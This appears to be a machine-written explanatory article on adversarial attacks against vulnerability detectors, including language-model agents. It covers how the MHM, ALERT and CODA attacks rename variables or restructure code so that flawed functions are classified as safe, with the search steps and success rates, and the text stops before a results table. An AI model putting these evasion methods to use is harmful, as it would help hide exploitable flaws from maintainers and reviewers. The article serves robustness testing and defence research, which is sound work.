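# Realistic adversarial code: attacks on vulnerability detectors that resemble developers' own edits

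## Vulnerability detectors, behaviour-preserving edits and what counts as realistic

A vulnerability detector is a machine-learning model or AI agent that reads a program's source code and reports security flaws, such as a place where the program can write past the end of a block of memory. Developers use detectors to find flaws before attackers do. To test a detector's reliability, researchers often take code in which it has already found a flaw, rewrite the code so that it looks different but behaves exactly as before, flaw included, and run the detector again. If the detector now judges the code safe, the rewritten program is an adversarial example, meaning an altered input that a model gets wrong even though the correct answer has not changed.

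How much that failure shows depends on the rewrite. Any program has countless equivalent versions, most of which nobody would write, such as those with variables named with random letters or blocks that never run. Failing on those does not show whether a detector would also fail on ordinary code, so researchers have looked for rewrites that resemble developers' own edits. Naturalness is how far code reads as if an ordinary developer had written it in that place. To be realistic, the altered program must be natural, still work, keep its flaw and be something that could arise in practice.

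### What detectors take in and put out

The simplest detectors classify one function at a time. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) attacked one built on CodeBERT, a language model trained on a large body of code to fill in missing words. Further training on functions labelled vulnerable or safe turns such a model into a detector. Its input is the text of the function, split into short pieces (`index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`), and its output is a label with a confidence score. The input doesn't include the code that calls the function, and the detector can't run any code. Identifiers, the names of variables and functions, are part of the text, so renaming one changes the input.

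Graph-based detectors work from the structure of a function. In the usual pipeline, as described in *NATGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a parser first turns the code into one or more graphs. These can be a syntax tree, a control-flow graph, whose edges show which statement can run after which, or a data-dependency graph, whose edges link the place where a value is set to the places that use it. A neural network then combines information along the edges and classifies the function as vulnerable or not. Renaming a variable doesn't change the dependency edges, so Rath and colleagues expect it to affect these detectors less than changing a loop or a condition. This applies only to detectors that ignore names. GraphCodeBERT takes the text of the code as input as well as its data flow, and Yang and colleagues' renaming attack misled the detector built on it more often than the one built on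 CodeBERT.

The newest detectors are language-model agents. An agent receives a program's whole repository, searches its files, follows calls from one file to another, tries out inputs, and stops when it has an answer or has used up its budget. Its output may be a written report, but stricter tests require a proof-of-concept input that triggers the flaw. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses such tasks from the CyberGym benchmark, where the input must crash the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one.

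Companies now run such agents at scale. Microsoft's MDASH system sets more than 100 specialised agents on a codebase. Some flag suspicious code, others try to refute those findings, and a last stage tries to prove that the flaw is real. MDASH found 16 of the Windows flaws that Microsoft fixed in May 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026). Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which Microsoft and the code-hosting platform GitHub cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had fixed 55 of those flaws by 15 November, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). Cybernews' *OpenAI's agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions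 of dollars* reports that an OpenAI agent flagged 2,308 possible flaws in the Linux kernel and reproduced 1,724 of them.

Counts like these do not show how much a detector misses. Measuring that requires known flaws, which a model may already remember. The AI company Anthropic tested its models on 21 logic bugs (cases where software breaks a rule it should follow) from four open-source projects. Given only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered 11 of them by code review, and the later Mythos 5.2 found 15. But when the testers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that had become public by the end of 2024, as described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Some of the score on old bugs may therefore come from memory, and rewriting a program at least gives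 the model new text to review.

### Edits that leave behaviour alone

A behaviour-preserving transformation, often called "semantics-preserving" in the literature, rewrites a program without changing what it does. The function below adds up a list of prices. Three equivalent versions follow: one with new names, one with a different kind of loop, and one with dead code (code that can never affect the result).

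```c
/* original */
int total(int *prices, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        sum += prices[i];
    }
    return sum;
}

/* renamed */
int total(int *costs, int count) {
    int result = 0;
    for (int k = 0; k < count; k++) {
        result += costs[k];
    }
    return result;
}

/* restructured */
int total(int *prices, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    int i = 0;
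    while (i < n) {
        sum += prices[i];
        i++;
    }
    return sum;
}

/* padded with dead code */
int total(int *prices, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    if (0) {
        sum = 99;
    }
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        sum += prices[i];
    }
    return sum;
}
```

All four versions return the same number for the same list. The renamed and restructured versions would look ordinary to a reader, but the padded one would be surprising because its `if (0)` block never runs and has no purpose.

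Even simple rewriting rules can change what a program does. Converting a `for` loop to a `while` loop moves the `i++` to the end of the body, where a `continue` statement would skip it, and the new loop might never stop. Swapping the two halves of `p != NULL && p->length > 0` makes the program read from `p` before checking that `p` points to anything, so it could crash. Careless edits like these add a new flaw to the program, and a test built on them measures nothing useful.

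Researchers use these edits in metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two outputs when it is hard to say what each output should be. For example, a tester can check that sin(π − x) equals sin(x) without knowing the sine of any particular number, and a program that breaks this relation has a bug. For code models, the relation is that equivalent programs should get the same answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies that test code models this way, on vulnerability detection and many other tasks, and counted 121 different transformations. Renaming appeared in 86.5% of the studies, dead code in 64.5% and changes to control flow, such as swapping one kind of loop for another, in 58%. Changes to whole functions appeared in only 24.5%, and swaps of one library call for an equivalent one in 6%.

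Those shares show which edits are easy to automate, and are a poor guide to what developers do. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, chose renaming and dead code because a tool can apply both safely without analysing the program, whereas reordering statements requires deeper analysis. Programmers routinely move repeated lines into a separate function, but this edit is comparatively rare in the tests. Asgari and colleagues recommend that future studies measure, among other things, how natural and readable the transformed code is and how often it still compiles.

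### The attack as a search

Yefet and colleagues put the attacker's task in a form that later work has largely kept. Start from a program that the model gets right, and look for an equivalent program that the model gets wrong. For a vulnerability detector D and a program P with a flaw that D reports, the attacker wants a program P′ such that

- P′ behaves like P on ordinary inputs,
- P′ still has the flaw, and
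- D reports P′ as safe.

A function with ten variables and a thousand possible names for each has about 10³⁰ renamed versions, too many for an attacker to try them all. Yefet and colleagues assumed a white-box setting, in which the attacker can look inside the model. They calculated which renaming would push the model's answer furthest in the direction they wanted, made that change, and repeated. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, and so has to try edits and check how the answer or confidence score changes.

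In their best-known example, a model predicts a name for a piece of Java code. Given a function that sorts a list, it predicted "sort" with 98.54% confidence. When the attackers renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, the prediction became "contains", with 99.97% confidence. When they instead kept the original names and declared an unused variable called `upperhexdigits`, it became "escape". Across the models they tried, Yefet and colleagues could force a prediction they had chosen in up to 89% of cases. None of the three models was a vulnerability detector, though two, both graph networks, did the bug-related task of picking the right variable to fill a gap. The examples showed that models of code can depend heavily on text that has no effect on what the program does. They also look absurd, since no developer sorting numbers would call the list `ttypes`.

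Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, extended the search from single edits to sequences of edits, and measured how much the search adds to an attack's effect. On a model that names Java functions, inserting a print statement with random text lowered the accuracy score (F1, on a scale of 0 to 100) by 3.8 points from 41.4, while text chosen to mislead the model lowered it by 10.2 points. A result for "inserting print statements" therefore means little unless the paper reports how the attacker chose them. They also tested adversarial training, a defence in which the model learns from altered examples along with the originals, and found that training against single edits made models more robust against longer sequences too.

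The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs the model classified correctly before the attack but gets wrong after it. Suppose a detector examines 100 vulnerable functions and reports 80 of them. An attacker rewrites those 80, and the detector now misses 20. The attack success rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The rate excludes the 20 functions that the detector missed before the attack. Some researchers call the figure an evasion rate when, as here, it counts detected flaws that become undetected.

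The attack success rate depends on how many flaws the detector finds before the attack. A weaker detector that reports only 40 of the 100 functions and then misses 20 of those has a rate of 50%, although the attacker has hidden the same number of flaws. A detector that finds almost nothing can have a very low rate, because the rate covers only the functions it reported before the attack. The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each rewrite of a function had an independent 5% chance of fooling the detector, an attacker with ten tries would succeed about 40% of the time. Success rates from attacks with different numbers of tries are therefore not comparable, even if the edits are similar.

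### Constraints on an attack that must produce a real program

Early research on adversarial examples dealt mostly with images, where an attacker can change each pixel by an amount too small to see. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that code has no equivalent, because every edit is visible to anyone who looks. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) details a second difficulty. A model turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, before it decides anything. An attacker may be able to calculate which change in the features would fool the model, but there is in general no way to go from the changed features back to a program that has them. Edits also bring other changes with them. For example, adding one call to a library function may require a new import and valid arguments, and each of these shifts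 the features again in directions the attacker did not choose.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a successful attack on the features is necessary but not sufficient for a successful attack with a real object. An experiment that alters only the feature values can therefore produce attacks that nobody could carry out. They set four constraints to rule out such attacks, and say that anyone designing an attack should state these constraints in advance.

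The attacker has a fixed set of available transformations. In their experiments on Android malware, Pierazzi and colleagues only added code, which they took from harmless apps, because removing code could break the malware. Preserved semantics requires that the altered program still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, so under this definition two programs count as equivalent if they behave alike on every test in a chosen collection. Plausibility requires that the altered program look genuine to a person who inspects it. Robustness to preprocessing requires that it survive ordinary tools that may process the code before it reaches the model, such as one that deletes dead code.

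In symbols, let z be the original program, T a sequence of edits, and φ the step that turns a program into features. For a detector with two possible answers, let f be its score for "vulnerable" minus its score for "safe", so that a negative f means the detector calls the program safe. The attacker then tries to

minimise f(φ(T(z))) over all sequences T of available edits, subject to

- z and T(z) behaving alike on every test τ in the collection Υ,
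- T(z) passing every plausibility check π in the collection Π, and
- A(T(z)) = T(z) for every preprocessing tool A in the collection Λ.

The last line means that the tool finds nothing to change. The padded version of `total` does not meet this condition, because a tool that strips dead code would restore the original function exactly.

This framework comes from malware, and a study of vulnerability detectors must add the requirement that the altered program keep its flaw as well as its normal functions. A project's ordinary tests seldom trigger the flaw, since developers would otherwise have noticed it. Zhu and colleagues rebuild each altered program, run the project's own tests, and then check for the flaw by replaying the proof-of-concept input that originally triggered it. Passing these checks shows only that the original and altered programs behave the same on the inputs tried. Researchers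 must also judge what counts as the same behaviour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues treat an added print statement as harmless, which it is for most purposes, but the altered program would fail a test that compared everything it prints.

Plausibility is the loosest of the four constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues accept that it may need human judges, and researchers who study code define it in different ways. Yang and colleagues ask whether an altered program seems natural to human readers, given the surrounding code. Rath and colleagues call code natural if an average developer would have a reasonable chance of producing it. Zhu and colleagues use edits that follow patterns found repeatedly in real commits, the recorded changes to a codebase. These criteria can conflict, because a pattern that developers often use can still look odd where no developer would have had a reason to use it.

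### Three reasons for wanting realism

Researchers give three reasons for requiring realism: altered code has to get past human reviewers, test results should predict how a detector will do on code that developers write, and natural edits are hard to recognise and undo. These reasons are often given together, but they need different evidence.

The argument from review starts with an attacker who wants to plant a flaw in somebody else's project. Anyone can propose a change to a public GitHub repository through a pull request. Rath and colleagues assume that maintainers inspect these proposals with the help of automatic tools, including a vulnerability detector. The attacker has to get past both the tools and the maintainers, and the two use different information in the code. *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes code as having two channels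 for two audiences. One channel specifies what the computer should execute. The other, made up mainly of names and comments, explains the program to human readers, and the computer ignores it. Renaming is convenient for an attacker because it changes only the human channel, which many detectors also read.

Code can have an unnatural structure even when every name in it is well chosen. Casalnuovo and colleagues note that developers who could write the same calculation in many ways tend to settle on a few of them. For example, `i+1` and `1+i` compute the same value, but a reader may find one of them strange.

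Yang and colleagues support their case with a misreported figure on how strict human reviewers are. They write that 21.7% of patches (proposed changes, usually bug fixes) in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects were rejected because of bad names or violated coding conventions. *Writing Acceptable Patches* (Tao, Han and Kim, 2014), the study they cite, examined 300 patches that reviewers had already rejected and sorted the reasons the reviewers gave, often several for one patch. Violations of coding style made up 9.7% of the reasons and bad naming 6.3%, or 16.0% together. The total reaches 21.7% only if missing documentation, at 5.7%, is included. The figure is therefore a share of the reasons given for rejected patches, and it does not show how many patches are rejected because of a name.

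Tao and colleagues also asked 246 developers how decisive each reason was. The developers rated bad naming and style violations as less decisive than most other reasons, and well behind compilation errors, failed tests and new bugs. Reviewers do complain about poor names, but this evidence doesn't show that a poor name alone will keep a patch out. Unnecessary changes, which made up 11.9% of the reasons, deserve more attention than they get in this debate. Someone who turns a `for` loop in existing code into a `while` loop for no visible purpose may be told that the change is pointless, however natural the new loop looks. An attacker who submits new code avoids this problem because the reviewer has no earlier version to compare it with.

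Realistic edits also matter for predicting how often a detector will fail when nobody is attacking it. Asgari and colleagues warn that a model may miss a security flaw simply because the developers used different names or coding conventions. Buyers want to know how often that will happen in their own codebase. A failure on `ttypes` is little help, because that name will not appear there. Natural-looking edits are not enough either. An attack searches for the worst case, so it can show whether some plausible version of a function defeats the detector. To estimate how often ordinary code will defeat it, testers would have to sample edits in roughly the proportions developers make them, regardless of how the detector responds. Two equally natural test sets could give very different failure rates just because an attacker selected one of them.

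The third argument is that realistic edits are harder to undo once the other side knows about them. A defender can filter out dead code or give every variable a neutral name before the detector runs. Zhu and colleagues studied this with the roles reversed, where a program's owners make the edits to keep hostile agents from finding its flaws. They told an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which kind of edit they had used and let it try to undo the edits before looking for flaws. The agent recovered an average of 25.9 percentage points of success against conventional, synthetic edits such as renaming, but only 3.5 against edits modelled on real commits. A likely explanation is that the agent can see that a misleading name is wrong and fix it, but has no reason to suspect a helper function, since programs normally contain them.

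An edit that serves one of these purposes can fail another. Changing `prices` to `costs` would get past a reviewer, but a tool that renames every variable to `var1`, `var2` and so on would erase the change. A heavily scrambled function may be very hard to restore, but it would alarm anyone who opened the file. In the setting that Zhu and colleagues study, the people making the edits own the code, so they have no reviewer to deceive, but their developers still have to work with the result.

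## The ALERT attack, which renames variables to fit their context

ALERT (Naturalness Aware Attack) renames variables to suit the surrounding code. Yang and colleagues presented it in 2022 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Earlier attacks on code models only had to preserve the program's behavior. Yang and colleagues also required the result to look natural to human readers, and say they were the first to stress this for code.

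They attacked two detectors, made by training CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT further on 27,318 C functions from two open-source projects, the video library FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. These detectors are now outdated. According to *SoK*, a survey by Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) of 149 papers on the security of AI for code, large language models have dominated the field since 2023. The success rates below are therefore little evidence of how the attack would do against a detector deployed today.

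Current language models still have the weakness that ALERT exploits. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested such models on programs whose names were progressively less informative, and then misleading. Performance generally fell, and the models' answers often matched what a false name suggested. The problem persisted across different prompts and after further training.

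### Random names: the MHM attack

ALERT's predecessor is MHM, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, from *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020). MHM picks one of the identifiers defined in the code at random, then draws a new name for it from a large vocabulary. Every candidate name has an equal chance, and the method makes no attempt to prefer similar names, such as `cnt` for `count`. MHM then queries the target model to decide whether to keep the change. If C(x)[y] is the model's confidence in the correct answer y for program x, and x′ is the renamed program, MHM keeps the new name with probability

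α = min{1, (1 − C(x′)[y]) / (1 − C(x)[y])}.

A name that lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 gives a ratio of 2, so MHM always keeps it. A name that raises the confidence from 0.8 to 0.9 gives a ratio of 0.5, so MHM keeps it half the time. Sometimes keeping a worse name helps the search leave dead ends.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested MHM on two models that recognise which programming exercise a piece of code solves. It fooled them in 71.3% and 92.1% of cases. Neither was a vulnerability detector, but Yang and colleagues later adapted MHM to that task and used this short function to compare it with ALERT:

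```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

MHM renamed the variable `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, and ALERT renamed it to `queue`. Both new names changed the model's answer, though Yang and colleagues do not say that the function contains a flaw. MHM's choice looks like the name of a command handler and has no connection with a buffer. Yang and colleagues add that a very long name can shift a model's output just because the model splits it into many pieces. `queue` is short and somewhat closer in meaning, since a queue, like a buffer, can be empty.

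### How ALERT finds its candidate names

ALERT uses CodeBERT's ability to fill in missing words, known as masked language modelling, to suggest names:

1. It splits the variable's name into sub-tokens, the short pieces that the model reads.
2. For each sub-token, it has the model list the most likely replacements at that position, given the rest of the function.
3. It combines the replacements into whole names, puts each name into the code and runs the model again. This gives an embedding for each sub-token, a list of numbers that represents the sub-token in its context. ALERT joins the embeddings of one name end to end to form a single vector.
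4. It compares the candidate's vector v with the original name's vector u by cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. It then keeps the k most similar names. In the experiments ALERT generated 60 candidates for each place where a variable occurs, and k was 30.
5. It merges the lists for all the places where the variable occurs, and removes duplicates, reserved words of the programming language and anything else that is not a legal name.

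ALERT renames only local variables, changes every occurrence of each one, and avoids names the function already uses. The program therefore behaves as before and keeps any flaw it had. This is a practical advantage over structural edits, which are easier to get wrong.

Because ALERT merges the lists, a name that suited one line becomes a candidate for the whole function, even if it fits badly elsewhere. Names with different meanings can also have similar embeddings, because words that appear in similar contexts tend to. For example, `min` and `max` could have similar embeddings, even though swapping them would mislead readers.

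Joining sub-tokens can also produce names that are not words. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) introduces BeamAttack, a rival attack that also takes its candidates from CodeBERT. One successful attack changed `foundit` to `foundait` and `cookies` to `Cooks`. A reviewer would probably take `foundait` for a typing error.

### The greedy search and the genetic search

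With up to 30 names per occurrence and several variables per function, ALERT can't try every combination. It starts by estimating how much each variable matters to the detector. It hides one occurrence of the variable behind a placeholder for an unknown word, notes how far the confidence in the correct answer falls, and adds up the falls over all occurrences:

importance(v) = Σᵢ ( M(c)[y] − M(c₋ᵢ)[y] ).

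Here c is the code, M(c)[y] is the detector's confidence in the correct label y, and c₋ᵢ is the code with occurrence i hidden. Suppose a variable occurs twice and the detector's confidence is 0.70. If the confidence falls to 0.62 when ALERT hides one occurrence and to 0.65 when it hides the other, the variable's importance is 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. Because the drops are added, a variable that matters little in any one line can still rank high if it appears often.

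The greedy search begins with the most important variable and tries all its candidate names. If one changes the detector's answer, the attack succeeds and stops. Otherwise ALERT keeps the name that lowered the detector's confidence most and moves on to the next variable. It never revisits a renamed variable, so it can miss a pair of names that would change the answer together but have little effect separately.

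If the greedy search fails, ALERT runs a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of solutions over many rounds. Each solution is a list of renamings. The starting population has one solution for each variable, which renames only that variable, using the best name from the greedy search. In each round ALERT creates 64 new solutions. With a probability of 0.7 it makes one by joining the first part of one list to the rest of another, so a solution that renames `a` and `b` can combine with one that renames `c`. Otherwise it changes one name at random. The solutions that lower the detector's confidence most go through to the next round.

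The greedy search accounts for most of ALERT's successful attacks. Alone, it fooled the CodeBERT detector in 49.42% of cases, and adding the genetic search raised this to 53.62%. For GraphCodeBERT, the rate rose from 71.98% to 76.95%.

Yang and colleagues describe ALERT as a black-box attack, but it needs a good deal of access. The attacker has to see confidence scores, which a detector that only writes a report may not provide. The attacker also has to know or guess which pre-trained model the detector was built on, because ALERT takes its candidate names from that same model. The attack also requires many queries. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, repeated it and counted an average of about 1,080 queries per function against the CodeBERT detector.

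### What four programmers thought of the names

To test whether the names looked natural, Yang and colleagues recruited four programmers from outside the research team, each with a computer science degree and at least four years of programming experience. The programmers rated three altered versions of each of 100 C functions: one by ALERT, one by the original MHM, and one by a version of MHM limited to ALERT's candidate names. They saw each altered version beside the original code, with the changed names highlighted, but did not know which attack had produced it. They scored their agreement with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 to 5.

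ALERT's versions averaged 3.95. For the original MHM, the paper gives 2.18 in its introduction and 1.86 in its results section without explaining the difference, but both are far below ALERT's score. The restricted version of MHM scored only slightly below ALERT, so the natural look came mainly from the list of candidates rather than the search method.

The functions were not typical, however. Yang and colleagues chose only functions of up to 200 tokens that all three attacks had turned into adversarial examples, which left 196. A short function has less context for a new name to clash with. The test pairs also included no unaltered functions, so it is hard to say how far 3.95 falls below the score raters would give a developer's own choice of name. Later evidence is much less favourable. In *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the language model GPT-4 scored ALERT's output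 from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.94.

### How much success the constraint costs

ALERT's success rates of 53.62% and 76.95% count both vulnerable functions that the detector reported as safe after the renaming and safe functions that it reported as vulnerable, so they are not evasion rates. The detectors were also weak before the attack. They classified about 64% of functions correctly, while random guessing would get 50%.

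Limiting an attacker to natural names should make the attack harder, but the success rates in Yang and colleagues' paper don't show by how much. Yang and colleagues restricted MHM to ALERT's candidate names for this comparison and did not report its success rate with its own candidates. Under this restriction, MHM succeeded 35.66% of the time against CodeBERT and 55.17% against GraphCodeBERT.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues used the same data and detectors of the same accuracy but let MHM choose its own names, and it reached 50.51% and 75.19%. The restriction therefore seems to lower MHM's results by about 15 percentage points on one detector and 20 on the other. These figures come from separate studies, but the setups look comparable because Zhang, Ma and colleagues' rerun of ALERT came within three points of the original results. ALERT's better search makes up for the restriction, so ALERT does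 about as well with natural names as MHM does with any names.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues ran a cleaner test, changing the constraint but not the search, with their own attack, RNNS, which takes replacement names from real programs. RNNS normally accepts a name only if its embedding is close to the original's and its length differs by no more than about four characters. It fooled the CodeBERT detector in 69.18% of cases with these limits and 72.29% without them. On GraphCodeBERT, removing the limits raised the rate from 81.63% to 87.77%. This mild constraint therefore lowered the success rate by three to six percentage points. Even with its limits on, RNNS beat ALERT, which suggests that ALERT's short list of generated names limited its success. Nobody asked programmers to rate RNNS's names, though, so the names may be less natural than ALERT's.

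*Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) compares ALERT with random renaming, which has no naturalness requirement, on the models that Yang and colleagues published. Random renaming did better than ALERT on CodeBERT (62.0% against 53.6%) but worse on GraphCodeBERT (74.6% against 76.9%).

Results were very different for a more accurate detector. Du and colleagues trained CodeBERT on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of Java test cases for security tools, and the resulting detector was 98.70% accurate. MHM fooled it in 57.12% of cases, but ALERT did so in only 4.23%. Mu and colleagues found a similar gap on the same benchmark.

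| Study | Target model and code | MHM, any names | MHM, ALERT's names | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | CodeBERT, FFmpeg and QEMU | not reported | 35.66% | 53.62% |
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues | CodeBERT, FFmpeg and QEMU | 50.51% | not tested | 52.29% |
| Yang and colleagues | GraphCodeBERT, FFmpeg and QEMU | not reported | 55.17% | 76.95% |
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues | GraphCodeBERT, FFmpeg and QEMU | 75.19% | not tested | 74.29% |
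| Du and colleagues | CodeBERT, OWASP Benchmark | 57.12% | not tested | 4.23% |
| Mu and colleagues | CodeBERT, OWASP Benchmark | 41.94% | not tested | 1.67% |

A plausible explanation is that a detector with 64% accuracy has low confidence in many of its correct answers, so almost any new name can change them. An accurate and confident detector may need a more unusual input. Du and colleagues suggest that MHM succeeds so often because its names take the code far outside what the model saw in training. If so, ALERT's best-known figures come from the kind of detector on which requiring natural names lowers an attack's success rate least. A score of 98.70% on OWASP's purpose-written test cases does not show that a detector would do well on code from working projects. Even so, a team would have judged this detector fragile if it had tested only with MHM, and robust if it had tested only with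 ALERT.

### Training on ALERT's own examples

Yang and colleagues also used ALERT for adversarial training. They ran the attack on the functions in the detectors' training set and added at most one altered version of each function to the set. When the attack failed on a function, they added the version that had lowered the detector's confidence most. Then they trained the detectors further on the enlarged set.

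The test used the adversarial examples that ALERT had made earlier against the original detectors, which had by definition misclassified all of them. The retrained CodeBERT detector classified 88.11% of them correctly, and the retrained GraphCodeBERT 89.04%. On examples from the restricted version of MHM, the scores were 80.46% and 80.81%.

This shows that the detectors learned to handle ALERT's kind of renaming, but not that they became robust. Every test example used names that ALERT had picked from its candidate lists to exploit the old detectors. A real attacker would search for new names using the new detector's outputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues did run a fresh attack after training their models on MHM's examples in 2020, but they too used only the attack that had supplied the training data.

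Zhang, Ma and colleagues ran new attacks on the retrained CodeBERT detector that Yang and colleagues had published. MHM, using its own names, fooled the retrained detector in 92.23% of cases, compared with 50.51% for the original detector. RNNS fooled it in 95.37%, compared with 69.18%. The retrained detector was thus much easier to fool with names from outside ALERT's lists. The experiment does not show why, but the detector may have adapted to one narrow range of names and become worse at handling others.

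Retraining can work better than this. Zhang, Ma and colleagues retrained a CodeBERT detector on examples from RNNS, and new attacks by RNNS, MHM and ALERT then succeeded in 40.46%, 23.69% and 24.53% of cases. They used a different training method as well as different names, so it is unclear which explains the better result. On the OWASP Benchmark, an adversarially trained CodeBERT detector from Mu and colleagues resisted about 92% of examples from four familiar renaming attacks, but only 73% of those from RNNS, which was new to it.

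### Plausible names and accurate names

ALERT's constraint makes a new name unlikely to look absurd in its place. This is a real improvement on `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, and the user study supports it, at least for short functions. But a plausible name can still be inaccurate. A queue usually returns items in the order they arrived, but nothing in `buffer_empty` shows that this variable does so, and its type is still `Buffer`. A developer could trust the new name and misunderstand the code, or might notice the mismatch and ask about it in review.

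The user study can't separate naturalness from accuracy, because its statement covered both. A rater who found a name natural but slightly wrong had to give a single score. Raters also saw the original name, so they never had to infer the variable's purpose from the new one. Showing them only the altered code and asking what the variable holds would have tested accuracy better.

ALERT also checks each name separately. It builds all its candidate lists from the original function, so after renaming one variable, it still picks the next name from candidates that suit the old code. Names that each fit the original function may not make sense together, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that a successful attack on the CodeBERT detector changed about 3.5 variables on average. The search also treats every name on a list as equally acceptable, so it may choose the thirtieth most similar name if that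 is the one that misleads the detector.

Finally, ALERT gives no reason for renaming a variable. Yang and colleagues asked their raters whether the new name looked natural, not whether they would accept a patch that replaced `buffer` with `queue`. Tao and colleagues found that reviewers' reasons for rejecting patches included unnecessary changes, and a patch that only renames a clearly named variable could easily be rejected for that reason.

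## The CODA attack, which borrows names and structures from existing programs

CODA (Code Difference guided Adversarial example generation) takes names and structures from programs that people have already written, whereas ALERT gets its replacement names from a language model. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) describe the attack in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*. It starts from pairs of similar programs that a model classifies differently, because something in the differences between the two programs must account for the different classifications. CODA copies names and equivalent kinds of loop into the program under attack, but leaves out differences that would alter what the program does, such as a changed calculation. It then checks whether the model's classification changes.

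This makes the search much smaller, because a few dozen similar programs contain only a limited number of names, while almost any string of letters can be a variable name. The names also come from human authors, so the result seems likely to look natural.

### How CODA chooses its reference programs

CODA borrows from reference programs, which it takes from the target model's training data. It chooses programs that the model classifies correctly and that belong to the class the model ranks second most likely for the program under attack. A vulnerability detector has only two classes, so for a function it labels vulnerable, the reference programs are safe functions.

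CODA draws 256 of these programs at random and keeps the 64 most similar to the target program. To measure similarity, it first replaces every identifier with the same placeholder, so that differences in naming don't hide a similar structure. It then uses CodeBERT to turn each program into a vector and compares the vectors by cosine similarity.

An outside attacker would rarely have a detector's training data. But Tian and colleagues present CODA as a testing tool, and a team testing its own detector would have the data. CODA needs less access than ALERT in another respect, because it never uses confidence scores to choose between edits. With a two-class detector, the label alone is enough.

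### Structure first, then names

CODA has 20 rewriting rules of four kinds. They swap `for` and `while` loops, rearrange `if` branches, rewrite calculations (`i += 1` for `i++`, for example), and replace a constant with a variable that holds it, or the reverse. For each rule, CODA counts how often the old form and the new form occur in the reference programs. If the counts are n_old and n_new, it rewrites each occurrence of the old form in the target program with probability

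p = n_new / (n_old + n_new).

If the reference programs contain 30 `for` loops and 90 `while` loops, CODA gives each `for` loop in the target a 75% chance of becoming a `while` loop. It makes 64 versions this way and, without using the detector, keeps the one most similar on average to the reference programs.

CODA then pairs each name in the target program with each name in the reference programs. It uses FastText, a word-embedding model, to turn every name into a vector, and ranks the pairs by cosine similarity. It applies the renamings in order from most to least similar, skipping any that would create a duplicate name, and queries the detector after each one. It stops when the detector's answer changes or the pairs run out. CODA sets no minimum similarity, so the harder a program is to attack, the less similar the names it tries.

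Tian and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that recognises what a program does. The fragments below are from their example, with comments in place of the omitted code.

```c
/* target program: sorts an array */
void f1(int a[], int n) {
    for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        /* compare neighbours and swap them */
    }
}

/* reference program: checks for a palindrome */
int f2(int t[], int len) {
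    while (len != 0) {
        t[i] = len % 10;
        len /= 10;
        /* move to the next digit */
    }
    /* compare the digits from both ends */
}

/* altered program: still sorts the array */
void f3(int t[], int len) {
    i = 0;
    while (i < len) {
        /* compare neighbours and swap them, then increase i */
    }
}
```

CodeBERT classified the original as a sorting program with 96.52% confidence. After CODA changed the loops and renamed `a` to `t` and `n` to `len`, CodeBERT classified it as a palindrome check with 90.88% confidence. The other two attacks in the comparison, ALERT and CARROT, failed on this program.

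Renaming `n` to `len` makes the sorting program clearer, because the variable holds the length of the array. This is luck, since CODA compares the names themselves and ignores what each variable is for. In the reference program, where the name comes from, `len` is a poor choice because it holds the number whose digits the loop reads.

### Results on vulnerability detectors

CARROT renames identifiers and inserts dead code. It chooses these edits by hill climbing, a search that repeatedly makes the small change that helps most. The model's predictions guide the search, along with its gradients, which estimate how changes to the input would affect those predictions. Unlike ALERT, CARROT doesn't require its edits to look natural.

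Tian and colleagues tested the three attacks on five tasks: detecting vulnerabilities, spotting equivalent programs, identifying a program's author, recognising what a program does, and classifying defects. For each task they trained CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, a third pre-trained model of code, which made 15 target models. The vulnerability detectors used the same FFmpeg and QEMU functions as in the ALERT study. Their attack success rates were:

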